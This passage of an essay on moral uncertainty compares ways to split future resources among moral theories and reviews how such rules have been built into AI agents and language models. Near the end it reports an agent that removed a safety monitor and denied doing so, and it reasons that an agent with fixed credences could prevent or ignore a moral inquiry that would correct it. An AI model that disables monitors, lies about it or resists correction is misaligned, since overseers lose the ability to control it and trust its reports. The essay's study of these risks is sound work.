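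Under MEC, dividing resources can be better than committing them all to one option if each extra unit given to a theory adds less value than the last. Without diminishing returns, twice the resources produce twice the value. The 60/40 split then scores 60 on T1 and 40 on T2, for a weighted average of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52, while committing everything to A is worth 60.

Now suppose that value grows with the square root of the share, so that a quarter of the resources yields half of the possible value. If A gets a share a, the split is worth

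60√a + 40√(1 − a)

This is highest when the shares are in proportion to the squares of the credences, 0.36 to 0.16. A then gets 69 percent, and the split is worth 72.1. The 60/40 split is almost as good, at 71.8. If value grew with the logarithm of the share, MEC would recommend exactly 60/40, but giving a theory nothing would then count as an infinite loss, which is hard to believe.

The two approaches give very different allocations when the stakes differ between theories. If a point on T2 is worth ten points on T1, and value still grows with the square root of resources, MEC gives A about 2 percent of the resources. This allocation has an expected value of 404, compared with 299 for the 60/40 split.

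Diminishing returns also make waiting less attractive. Suppose the developer waits for the inquiry that is right 80 percent of the time and then chooses the best split. A verdict for T1 would raise A's share to 97 percent, and a verdict for T2 would cut it to 12 percent. On average the result is worth 82.8.

| Plan | Linear value | Square-root value |
|---|---|---|
| Commit everything to A | 60 | 60 |
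| Split 60/40 today | 52 | 71.8 |
| Best split today | 60 (all to A) | 72.1 (69% to A) |
| Wait, then choose the best split | 80 | 82.8 |
| Waiting is best if p exceeds | 0.75 | 0.87 |

As before, p is the chance that the later choice stays in good hands, and we assume the future is worth nothing if it doesn't. Dividing resources well today already captures much of the value that the inquiry would add, so the developer should accept less risk to gain the rest.

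Waiting can still be worthwhile under the property-rights approach. Like the believers in the parliament, Lloyd's imaginary owners each expect an infallible oracle to side with them. In his example, two owners would settle for 900 points each without the oracle. Each would give up as many as 100 points to consult it, because each expects to end up with all the resources and 1,000 points.

### Trading shares

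A proportional split can waste resources. In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is gravely wrong to create people. She can fund a fertility program that leads to two extra births, a contraception program that prevents two, or the Against Malaria Foundation.

| Use of all the money | Total utilitarianism | Anti-natalism |
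|---|---|---|
| Fertility program | 10 | −10 |
| Contraception program | −10 | 10 |
| Half to each | 0 | 0 |
| Malaria nets | 3 | 3 |

If each theory's owner funds their favorite program, the two programs cancel out. Both would do better by signing a contract to buy malaria nets. On these numbers, both owners do better with everything spent on nets than with no deal, as long as neither theory has more than 65 percent of Jane's credence. MEC recommends nets up to the same point. But if the credences were 60 and 40 percent, the owner with the larger share could bargain for some spending on their own program.

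In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes similar deals between real people. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a charity that supports gun control. Both would prefer that the $2,000 go to Oxfam, so they agree to send it there. The deal can make sense even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then value the two donations together at only $500 of campaigning for their own side, so they should still trade if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own cause.

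People can also trade when their causes don't conflict. In Ord's example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for what they regard as a large moral gain.

Such trades are rare, partly because they require unusual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't eating meat in secret. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which even Paul may not know. A website called Repledge planned to let American donors to opposing parties send matching amounts to charity instead, but it closed before anyone could trade, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

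Ord points out that traders have a default, which is what each would do without a deal, but that moral uncertainty has no equivalent. Giving each theory a proportional share of resources provides one. Kaczmarek and colleagues use this division as the default, or disagreement point, in Nash bargaining. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had left open which disagreement point to use.

### Theories that need only a little

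The gains from trade could be largest in space. In *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people would be content with a common-sense utopia and a small group are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get nearly the best future it could imagine.

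This works because the majority's view is satiable, meaning a limited amount of resources achieves almost everything it values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that T1 reaches its full 100 points with 1 percent of all resources, while T2 gains one point for every percent. Giving 1 percent to A and 99 percent to B then scores 100 on T1 and 99 on T2, for a weighted average of 99.6. An infallible inquiry could add only 0.4 points, so the developer would gain almost nothing by waiting.

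The result also holds if the common scale is far off. MEC would leave A with nothing only if a point on T2 were worth more than 150 points on T1. A theory that needs so little is worth including on almost any scale, although Moorhouse and MacAskill say in a note to the essay that the importance of satisfying satiable views depends on how people normalize them against unbounded ones.

People with separate shares may still neglect their shared aims. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses aims that many people hold for moral reasons, such as ending factory farming, but that each person values less than their own projects. Suppose a hundred people each value a unit of spending on their own project at 1 and a unit spent on a shared aim at 0.05. Acting alone, each would spend everything on their own project. If all hundred moved one unit to the shared aim, each would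 lose 1 and gain 100 × 0.05 = 5. A workable division of resources would therefore need some way for people to bind themselves to joint spending.

### Theories on which more is always better

Trade achieves much less if value is linear in resources on both theories. T1 then gets 60 percent of what it could have had, T2 gets 40 percent, and neither owner can gain except at the other's expense.

The exception is what Forethought's essay calls a hybrid good, a single use of resources that serves both theories. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. If a hybrid scored 70 on both T1 and T2, the developer should prefer it to A, and waiting would be better than the hybrid only if p exceeded 70/80, or about 0.88. But each theory's best use of resources is probably very specific, so a hybrid that does well on both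 may not exist.

Similar theories can be the hardest to reconcile. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most but disagree about which god to worship, so no act can satisfy them both. Either of them could strike a better deal with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a rich civilization could satisfy most people's wants and have plenty left over for anyone with larger moral ambitions. Some people might want endless copies of themselves, a collection of galaxies, or more shrines than a rival has. Billionaires today give away only about 6 percent of what their wealth could earn in a year. Enormous wealth might also shift people's attention to the wants that are hardest to satisfy.

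This gives a reason to agree on shares early, since a good division could become harder to reach while people wait to learn more. If people bargained today, many would be satisfied with goods they would soon have enough of, and would let others have the distant galaxies. Once they were rich, they might want the galaxies too. In another note, Moorhouse and MacAskill add that nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection. People may therefore accept a fair procedure today that they would reject once they knew how much they would lose under it.

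### Shares that other theories condemn

So far, what happens on one theory's share has been morally neutral according to the other. It could instead be abhorrent. For example, total utilitarians might fill their galaxies with minds that others regard as slaves, or a religious group might punish heretics forever.

If T1 deducts one point for every percent of resources given to B in the square-root example, the value of the 69/31 split falls from 72.1 to 53.7, which is worse than giving everything to A. The best split then gives B only 5 percent and is worth 64.4. If T1 deducts five points for every percent, B's share in the best split drops below half a percent.

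MEC handles this smoothly, at least when the theories have a common scale, but the property-rights approach has more trouble. A theory with a credence of 0.001 that recommends torturing sinners would own a thousandth of the universe. The other owners could give it resources in return for a promise not to torture anyone, but then it would benefit from having such cruel aims. Ord sees a similar danger in moral trade between people, since someone who doesn't care about animals could start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. He thinks people would stop offering such deals if they did more harm than good. Someone who only imagines a market among theories can't learn from experience in this way, so they would have to decide beforehand which uses of a share to forbid.

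On some views, using even a tiny share of resources for cruelty could cancel out all the good done with the rest. Suppose goods and bads are counted separately, and the total value of each has a limit. A small amount of resources might be enough to reach both limits. According to Forethought's essay, a large and varied civilization would then probably reach both, and if the limit on bads is at least as large as the limit on goods, the overall total could not be above zero.

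Resource owners can also make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Bob will wish she had never existed, whether or not he gives in. Suppose people use 1 percent of all resources to carry out the worst kind of threats. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future loses 2 percent of its value. If they count four to ten times as much, the range MacAskill favors, it loses 5 to 11 percent. If they count a hundred times as much, the future is worse than nothing.

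Better contracts won't necessarily solve this. Superintelligent AI might make promises impossible to break, which would help honest traders but also make threats more credible. Existing laws ban some kinds of extortion, but Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that nobody can clearly define all the threats that would destroy value. People with good values might be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to people with fewer scruples.

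A developer could reduce the danger by having a single AI manage every share according to fixed weights, instead of creating a separate AI for each theory. No part of the system would then gain by threatening another. The system would still face threats from outside, and this arrangement would concentrate a great deal of power in it.

### Rules that nobody can divide

Galaxies are easy to divide, but some choices have to apply to everyone. If nations allowed galaxy-destroying weapons in 40 percent of space, the rest would not be safe. Nations also can't give 60 percent of a legal right to a digital mind that moves between regions with different laws.

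Kaczmarek and colleagues give an example in which literally splitting resources leads to the worst outcome. Ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and a flood is coming. Someone has enough bricks to block one shaft completely, which would save the animals inside and drown the others. If the person leaves both shafts open, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. If the person uses half of the bricks on each shaft, all the animals die.

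Suppose they are evenly split between Peter Singer's view, on which the animals count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe. Singer's view favors blocking the canaries' shaft and Kagan's favors blocking the giraffes', so literally giving each theory its share would mean dividing the bricks between the shafts. Leaving both shafts open is much better. Going by the number of survivors, it scores 18 on Singer's view and 9 on Kagan's, while tossing a coin to decide which shaft to block would average 15 and 7.5.

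To reach this answer, Kaczmarek and colleagues replace shares of resources with lottery tickets, distributed in proportion to credence much as in Newberry and Ord's parliament, and let the owners sign contracts before the draw. Here both would agree to leave the shafts open. When no contract is possible, the decision-maker can either hold the lottery or choose the option most likely to win it. The three philosophers disagree about which to do. In a case where the lottery would leave a 10 percent chance of pushing a man in front of a trolley, one of them finds randomizing plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive.

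If A and B are incompatible rules for everyone, neither a lottery nor choosing the more likely winner really hedges between them. In the linear example, the lottery is worth 52, and choosing the more likely winner means committing to A, which is worth 60. Waiting is still worth 80. A developer therefore has more reason to leave the universal rules open than the division of galaxies, because a good split can often substitute for knowing how best to use the galaxies.

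The rules also affect what a share is worth. A majority could let a minority keep its galaxies but ban the one activity that the minority values. Forethought's essay compares this to the way most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs, which matter little to most people but a great deal to a few. Settling the shares before the rules may therefore leave some shares worthless.

### Allotting some now and holding the rest

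The developer can divide some of the resources now and the rest later. In the square-root example, A would get at least 12 percent and B at least 3 percent whatever the inquiry concluded. If the developer allots these shares now and holds the other 85 percent in reserve, it can still reach the best split after either verdict. Allotting the shares early therefore sacrifices nothing if all goes well, and it preserves 27.6 points if the reserve falls into the wrong hands and is worth nothing.

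This plan beats holding everything back whenever p is below 1, and it beats dividing everything today if p is above 0.81. The developer can do better still by allotting more as the danger grows:

| p | Divide everything today | Hold everything back | Best mixture | Allotted now to A | Allotted now to B | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 72.1 | 49.7 | 72.1 | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 72.1 | 58.0 | 72.6 | 58% | 22% | 20% |
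| 0.8 | 72.1 | 66.3 | 74.5 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 72.1 | 74.6 | 78.0 | 25% | 6% | 68% |

A reserve is worth having whenever p is above 0.625. A developer who thought the later choice had a 30 percent chance of going wrong should still hold back a fifth of the resources, but holding back everything would be a serious mistake.

The advantage of a mixture depends on diminishing returns. If value is linear, each percent committed to A is worth 0.6 points and each percent held back is worth 0.8p, so the developer should either commit everything to A or hold everything back. A mixture can be better in the linear case only if the early shares have some other effect. For example, people who already have a secure share may have less reason to seize control. Suppose p is 0.7, but giving 10 percent to A now would raise it to 0.8. The mixture is then worth 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 64 = 63.6 points, compared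 with 60 for committing everything to A and 56 for holding everything back.

Satiable theories are good candidates for early shares because they need little. So are theories that give special weight to people alive today, since their owners could take more now in return for less later. In Lloyd's example of such a deal, two owners each receive 50 units of a resource today and another 50 later. The best purchase is available only today on one theory and only later on the other. Both owners end up with 750 points if each spends their own units as they come, but with 1,100 if one controls all of today's units and the other controls all of the later ones.

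Nobody would have to use the early shares right away. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to bargain before settling space widely, and so to trade options and claims on resources that nobody has reached yet. Giving a theory a share can also leave open how to use that share. Two people who agreed on classical utilitarianism could still disagree about which experiences are best, and so about almost everything that should happen in their galaxies.

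These figures all assume that whoever seizes the reserve will leave the early shares alone, which will be true only if someone, or some AI, can defend them. But protection that stops a tyrant from taking the shares also makes them hard for people to correct. Lloyd thinks that a theory should lose its claims when people stop believing in it, even claims it acquired by contract, because nobody should be ruled by "the dead hand" of their past credences. The more resources a developer allots permanently, the more likely it is that new moral information will make the allotment look wrong. Shares of 12 percent for A and 3 percent for B largely avoid this conflict, because neither result of the inquiry would be a reason to reduce them.

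## How moral uncertainty has been built into AI systems

Programmers can write most of the decision rules discussed so far into software, and researchers have tried several of them on small problems. Kyle Bogosian proposed building such rules into machines in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines* (2017), and gave two reasons not to build a machine around a single moral theory. The first is that engineers, policymakers and philosophers who disagree about ethics would find it hard to cooperate on such a machine. The second is that when opinion is divided among many theories, whichever one they picked would probably be wrong.

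Bogosian's machine would use MEC instead. It would average the scores of theories that share a scale, give Borda points to theories that only rank options, and divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation before weighting them by credence. The credences could come from a survey of how many philosophers accept each theory. He wanted to calculate the standard deviations over a representative set of actions, so that the machine could distinguish important choices from trivial ones under a given theory. But someone would have to decide which actions are representative. He also left the algorithms and experiments to others.

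### An agent with several reward functions

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built agents of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. They replaced the usual single reward with one for each moral theory. If the theories share a scale, the program can combine them:

R(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ Cᵢ × Wᵢ(s, a, s′)

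This formula applies MEC to each step, where s is the agent's situation, a is its action and s′ is the resulting situation. Wᵢ is the choiceworthiness of that step according to theory i, and Cᵢ is the credence in that theory.

Their test cases are trolley problems on a small grid. A trolley moves toward X people, and the agent can divert it onto a single bystander by reaching a switch. Under the utilitarian theory, everyone harmed counts, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under the duty-based theory, only harm the agent causes counts, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0.

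With five people on the track, MEC favors switching if the credence in utilitarianism is above 20 percent. But if a programmer recorded the utilitarian scores in millionths of a unit, those scores would be a million times larger, and a credence of about one in four million would be enough. Training wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the agent would be earning exactly the reward the programmer defined.

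Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarianism and duty-based theories share a scale, so they tested two rules under which a theory's influence should depend only on its credence.

In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory, and every program starts with the same budget of votes. At each step, the programs spend votes for or against the available actions. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. Each program learns to vote to get the best results for its own theory. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no program could do better by changing only its own votes. The rule is unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use.

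Variance voting leaves no room for tactics. The agent itself works out how good each action is on each theory, normalizes the results, and picks the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the total choiceworthiness that theory i can expect from an action and everything that follows it, μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions, and σᵢ measures how much Qᵢ varies between actions.

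Philosophers usually discuss single choices, so Ecoffet and Lehman had to adapt the rule for an agent that makes many small ones. They calculate Qᵢ assuming that later choices will also be compromises, because assuming that theory i would decide them all would make Qᵢ too high. They also average the variance over all the situations the agent meets. In a choice between two options, normalizing within that choice alone would make every theory's preference equally strong, whether one life or a hundred were at stake. Averaging over many situations preserves the difference, but it also means that whoever selects the training situations helps determine how much the theories count relative to each other. If the training included many large disasters, the utilitarian theory's preference about an ordinary accident would count for less.

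### What the agents did

| Test | What Ecoffet and Lehman hoped for | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trolley problem | More switching as X rises | Followed the more probable theory, whatever X was | Switched more readily as X rose |
| Two trolley problems in a row | The same | Took some account of X in the first problem | Switched more readily as X rose |
| A compromise is available | Compromise when credences are close | Almost never compromised | Compromised |
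| An extra option that no theory favors | No effect | No effect | Became more likely to do nothing |

When Nash voting covers only one decision, neither program gains anything by saving votes. Both cast all their votes, and the theory with the higher credence wins, just as under My Favourite Theory. If a second decision with unknown stakes will follow, a program gains by saving votes when little is at stake in the first. A participant in the online discussion of the moral parliament had suggested much the same remedy.

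In the test of compromise, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it onto two people, or do nothing:

| Action | Utilitarianism | Duty-based theory |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert onto two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

If these scores are taken at face value and X is 5, diverting the trolley has the highest expected choiceworthiness whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25 and 75 percent. Under Nash voting, the program with even slightly more credence could counter the other's votes and get its favorite option. The programs sometimes compromised if they had trained without knowing which theory they would face.

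Variance voting failed the last test. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on the duty-based theory. Neither theory would ever choose it, but it increases the variance of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the duty-based scores, which weakens the utilitarian preference for switching. In a simplified calculation with a single choice, five people on the track, and scores normalized within that choice, the agent switches when its credence in utilitarianism is above 50 percent. Adding the doomsday option raises that threshold to about 89 percent.

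No rule of this kind can avoid every such problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if a voting rule involves no chance, always respects unanimous preferences and is never affected by irrelevant options, it must let a single voter decide everything. Variance voting respects unanimous preferences, so it must sometimes be affected by irrelevant options. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but haven't proved, that Nash voting instead sometimes fails to respect unanimous preferences. They also found that Nash voting often failed to settle into a stable pattern. They raise the untested possibility that a program might create high-stakes situations for its rivals to make them use up their votes.

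These experiments are good evidence about how the rules behave, because the grids are simple enough to show why each rule fails. They are weak evidence that either rule would make an AI act well, because the researchers wrote all the scores by hand and judged success by their own view that an agent should compromise when its credences are close.

### Combining models trained on different theories

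Scores written by hand for a few squares on a grid don't help with everyday questions in English. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) had language models produce the scores instead. They trained three copies of the language model DeBERTa-v3 on examples written to reflect utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, and combined the outputs using a version of Bogosian's procedure.

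They gave the three theories equal weight because a survey of philosophers had found support of 32 percent for consequentialism, 31 percent for duty-based ethics and 37 percent for virtue ethics. Utilitarianism received the full weight for consequentialism, although it is only one form of it. They normalized over the available actions instead of Bogosian's representative set, which they found too hard to choose.

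On a test of common-sense moral judgments about short descriptions of actions, the combined system did better than any of its parts:

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Duty-based model | 71.5% |
| Utilitarian model | 76.5% |
| Virtue model | 77.1% |
| All three combined | 82.3% |

Three doctoral students in philosophy then compared the combined system with Delphi, a model trained directly on people's everyday moral judgments. The students' judgments matched the combined system's in 14 of 16 cases and Delphi's in 13, a difference too small to mean much. All three said neither system would help an expert think about ethics, because neither gave reasons.

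The improvement from combining the models may have little to do with moral uncertainty. Three imperfect classifiers are often more accurate when combined, because some of their errors cancel out. The test also measured agreement with common sense, which a moral theory may correctly contradict, and it included no real dilemmas.

It is also doubtful that the models represented the theories. The people who wrote the utilitarian examples considered only the well-being of the person described, not that of everyone affected. The duty-based model output the probability that an act is permissible, which, as Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge, isn't a measure of choiceworthiness. A model can assign a very high probability to a white lie being wrong even if the lie is only slightly wrong.

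### Credences that change with the situation

Both of these projects use the same credences in every situation. Szabo and Modgil think the credences should vary, and they imagine a firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country, with time to save only one of two rooms. The right-hand room holds an unconscious patient, and the left-hand room holds insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade continues. The robot predicts that the blockade will continue, but a more powerful computer would have predicted that it will probably end soon.

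Szabo and Modgil propose multiplying the credence in each theory by a number between 0 and 1 for how well the theory can be used to judge that action, and then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the robot has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty to rescue people in immediate danger. If its utilitarian forecast about the insulin gets a factor of 0.1, the weight of utilitarianism for the left-hand room falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.4), or about 0.13. The weights for the right-hand room don't change. The adjustment doesn't change the decision in this example, because the robot would have saved the patient anyway on the scores Szabo and Modgil assign.

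It does make a difference in the example of a choice that goes against both theories. That example replaces the duty-based theory with two-level utilitarianism, under which an agent follows moral rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences.

| Room | Act utilitarianism | Two-level utilitarianism | Average with fixed credences | Average with adjusted credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
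| Left (insulin) | 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Right (patient) | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left-hand room higher, but the robot goes right. Two-level utilitarianism has a reliable rule about rescuing patients, which raises its weight for the right-hand room from 0.4 to 0.87, and it scores both rooms highly. Szabo and Modgil compare this reversal to admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where individual departments admitted women at higher rates than men but the university as a whole did not, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. They conclude that the reversal is acceptable.

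It is hard to agree, because the reversal depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Two-level utilitarianism would rank every option and gamble the same way if its scores were 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3. With those scores, the left-hand room would average 1 and the right-hand room 0, so the robot would go left. Subtracting 3 from all of one theory's scores changes nothing under ordinary MEC, and it matters here only because the weights differ from one action to another.

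The robot could also handle a shaky forecast more simply, by lowering its estimate of how many lives the insulin will save and leaving its credence in utilitarianism alone. Adjusting the credence makes more sense if it stands for the share of people who want a machine to use a theory, which is how Szabo and Modgil mainly use the term. But a credence in that sense doesn't measure how likely the theory is to be true, which is the sense the case for deferring depends on.

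They also sketch an assistant that would adjust its user's credences through conversation. Sally is planning a holiday and prefers Malaga to Lanzarote because the trip would cause lower emissions. The assistant reminds her that she has previously insisted on good-value hotels, which favors Lanzarote. She answers that sustainability matters more this time, and the assistant remembers that for later. The user controls the updating, which works well for a holiday that affects mainly her, but much less well for values that will govern everyone.

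### Open moral questions in developers' documents

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, deals with moral disagreement largely by specifying who may decide what. In October 2026, the company reorganized it around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

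Under OpenAI's new Model Spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) already separated fixed rules from defaults that developers or users could override. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules in the new version are still defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection.

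On the largest moral questions, OpenAI's Model Spec comes close to deferring. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". The model may consider what people would think if they had more information and time, and may raise those considerations with them. But it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. In the invented example, a model that predicted people would settle on value set A after long reflection could explain why, but should not act as if they had already chosen it.

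The same approach applies to OpenAI's own instructions, including those in the Spec. The model should say when it disagrees, and should support people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. A model that behaves this way resembles an AI with interim aims, and the approach doesn't require anyone to assign credences to moral theories.

The Spec does require some moral commitments. A theory on which only outcomes matter could favor an AI that overrode people's worst mistakes, and the Spec rules that out. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, describes human control as part of the company leaders' core belief and as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They may well be right, but keeping people in control doesn't settle which people should have it. According to Mowshowitz, the Spec is the only source of instructions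 at the highest level. OpenAI writes the Spec, so how well it defers the big questions depends partly on who runs OpenAI.

The order of authority also does little to settle conflicts among the five values, which Mowshowitz notes are frequent. It can determine whether a model should follow a user or a developer, but not how much weight to give honesty when a truthful answer would cause harm. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so the model learns little from them about hard cases.

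The revision also removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI described this as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a style, which suggests that deciding what counts as style is also a moral judgment.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. He thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. Neither emphasis is neutral, because rules of action fit most naturally with duty-based ethics and character with virtue ethics, two of the three theories that Takeshita and colleagues tried to balance. Still, a utilitarian could support either emphasis as a practical way to get good results, so a developer can choose between them without deciding which theory is true.

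Under another of the Spec's defaults, a model should approach questions objectively and not guess what the user wants to hear, unless the user asks it to argue for one side. This could affect how well people choose an AI's values later. If a widely used model pushed everyone toward the same moral view, their agreement would be poor evidence that the view was correct.

A written policy of deferring is useful only if models follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An AI that did this with more at stake could prevent people from making the later choice of values.

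### Why a fixed average is not uncertainty

Ecoffet and Lehman's agents cannot learn which moral theory is true. Designers set the agents' credences, perhaps with the help of a survey, and Ecoffet and Lehman leave agents that revise their own credences to future research. However, they train an agent under many different credences from the start, so that designers can change its credences later without retraining it. This would help a developer who wanted to use an AI while moral inquiry continued.

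A capable agent might resist the change, however. Suppose an agent in the invented example maximizes 0.6 times the T1 score plus 0.4 times the T2 score. If it chooses value set A for the future, its reward is 60. If it instead lets people hold an inquiry that is right 80 percent of the time and reset its credences to match the verdict, its expected reward by its present weights is only 51.2, the same figure that plain averaging gave for waiting. It would therefore have a reason to prevent the inquiry or ignore the result.

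Such an agent is certain of a mixture of two theories rather than uncertain about ethics, and it would defend that mixture as firmly as another AI might defend T1. An agent that instead treated T1 and T2 as rival hypotheses about what it ought to do would value the same inquiry at 80, and so would have a reason to help with it. The plain and conditional forms of MEC differ in the same way in Russell's oracle case, but here the difference determines whether people can correct the AI.

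Even the second agent's cooperation depends on the reliability its designers assign to the inquiry. If they set this at 55 percent, following the verdict would be worth only 55 to the agent, and it would expect to do better by committing to A. The designers could require it to accept correction whatever it calculates, as the Model Spec does, or divide control among several AIs and keep a veto, as Dale and Saad suggest. Both remedies leave the updating to people, so they depend on how well people do it.
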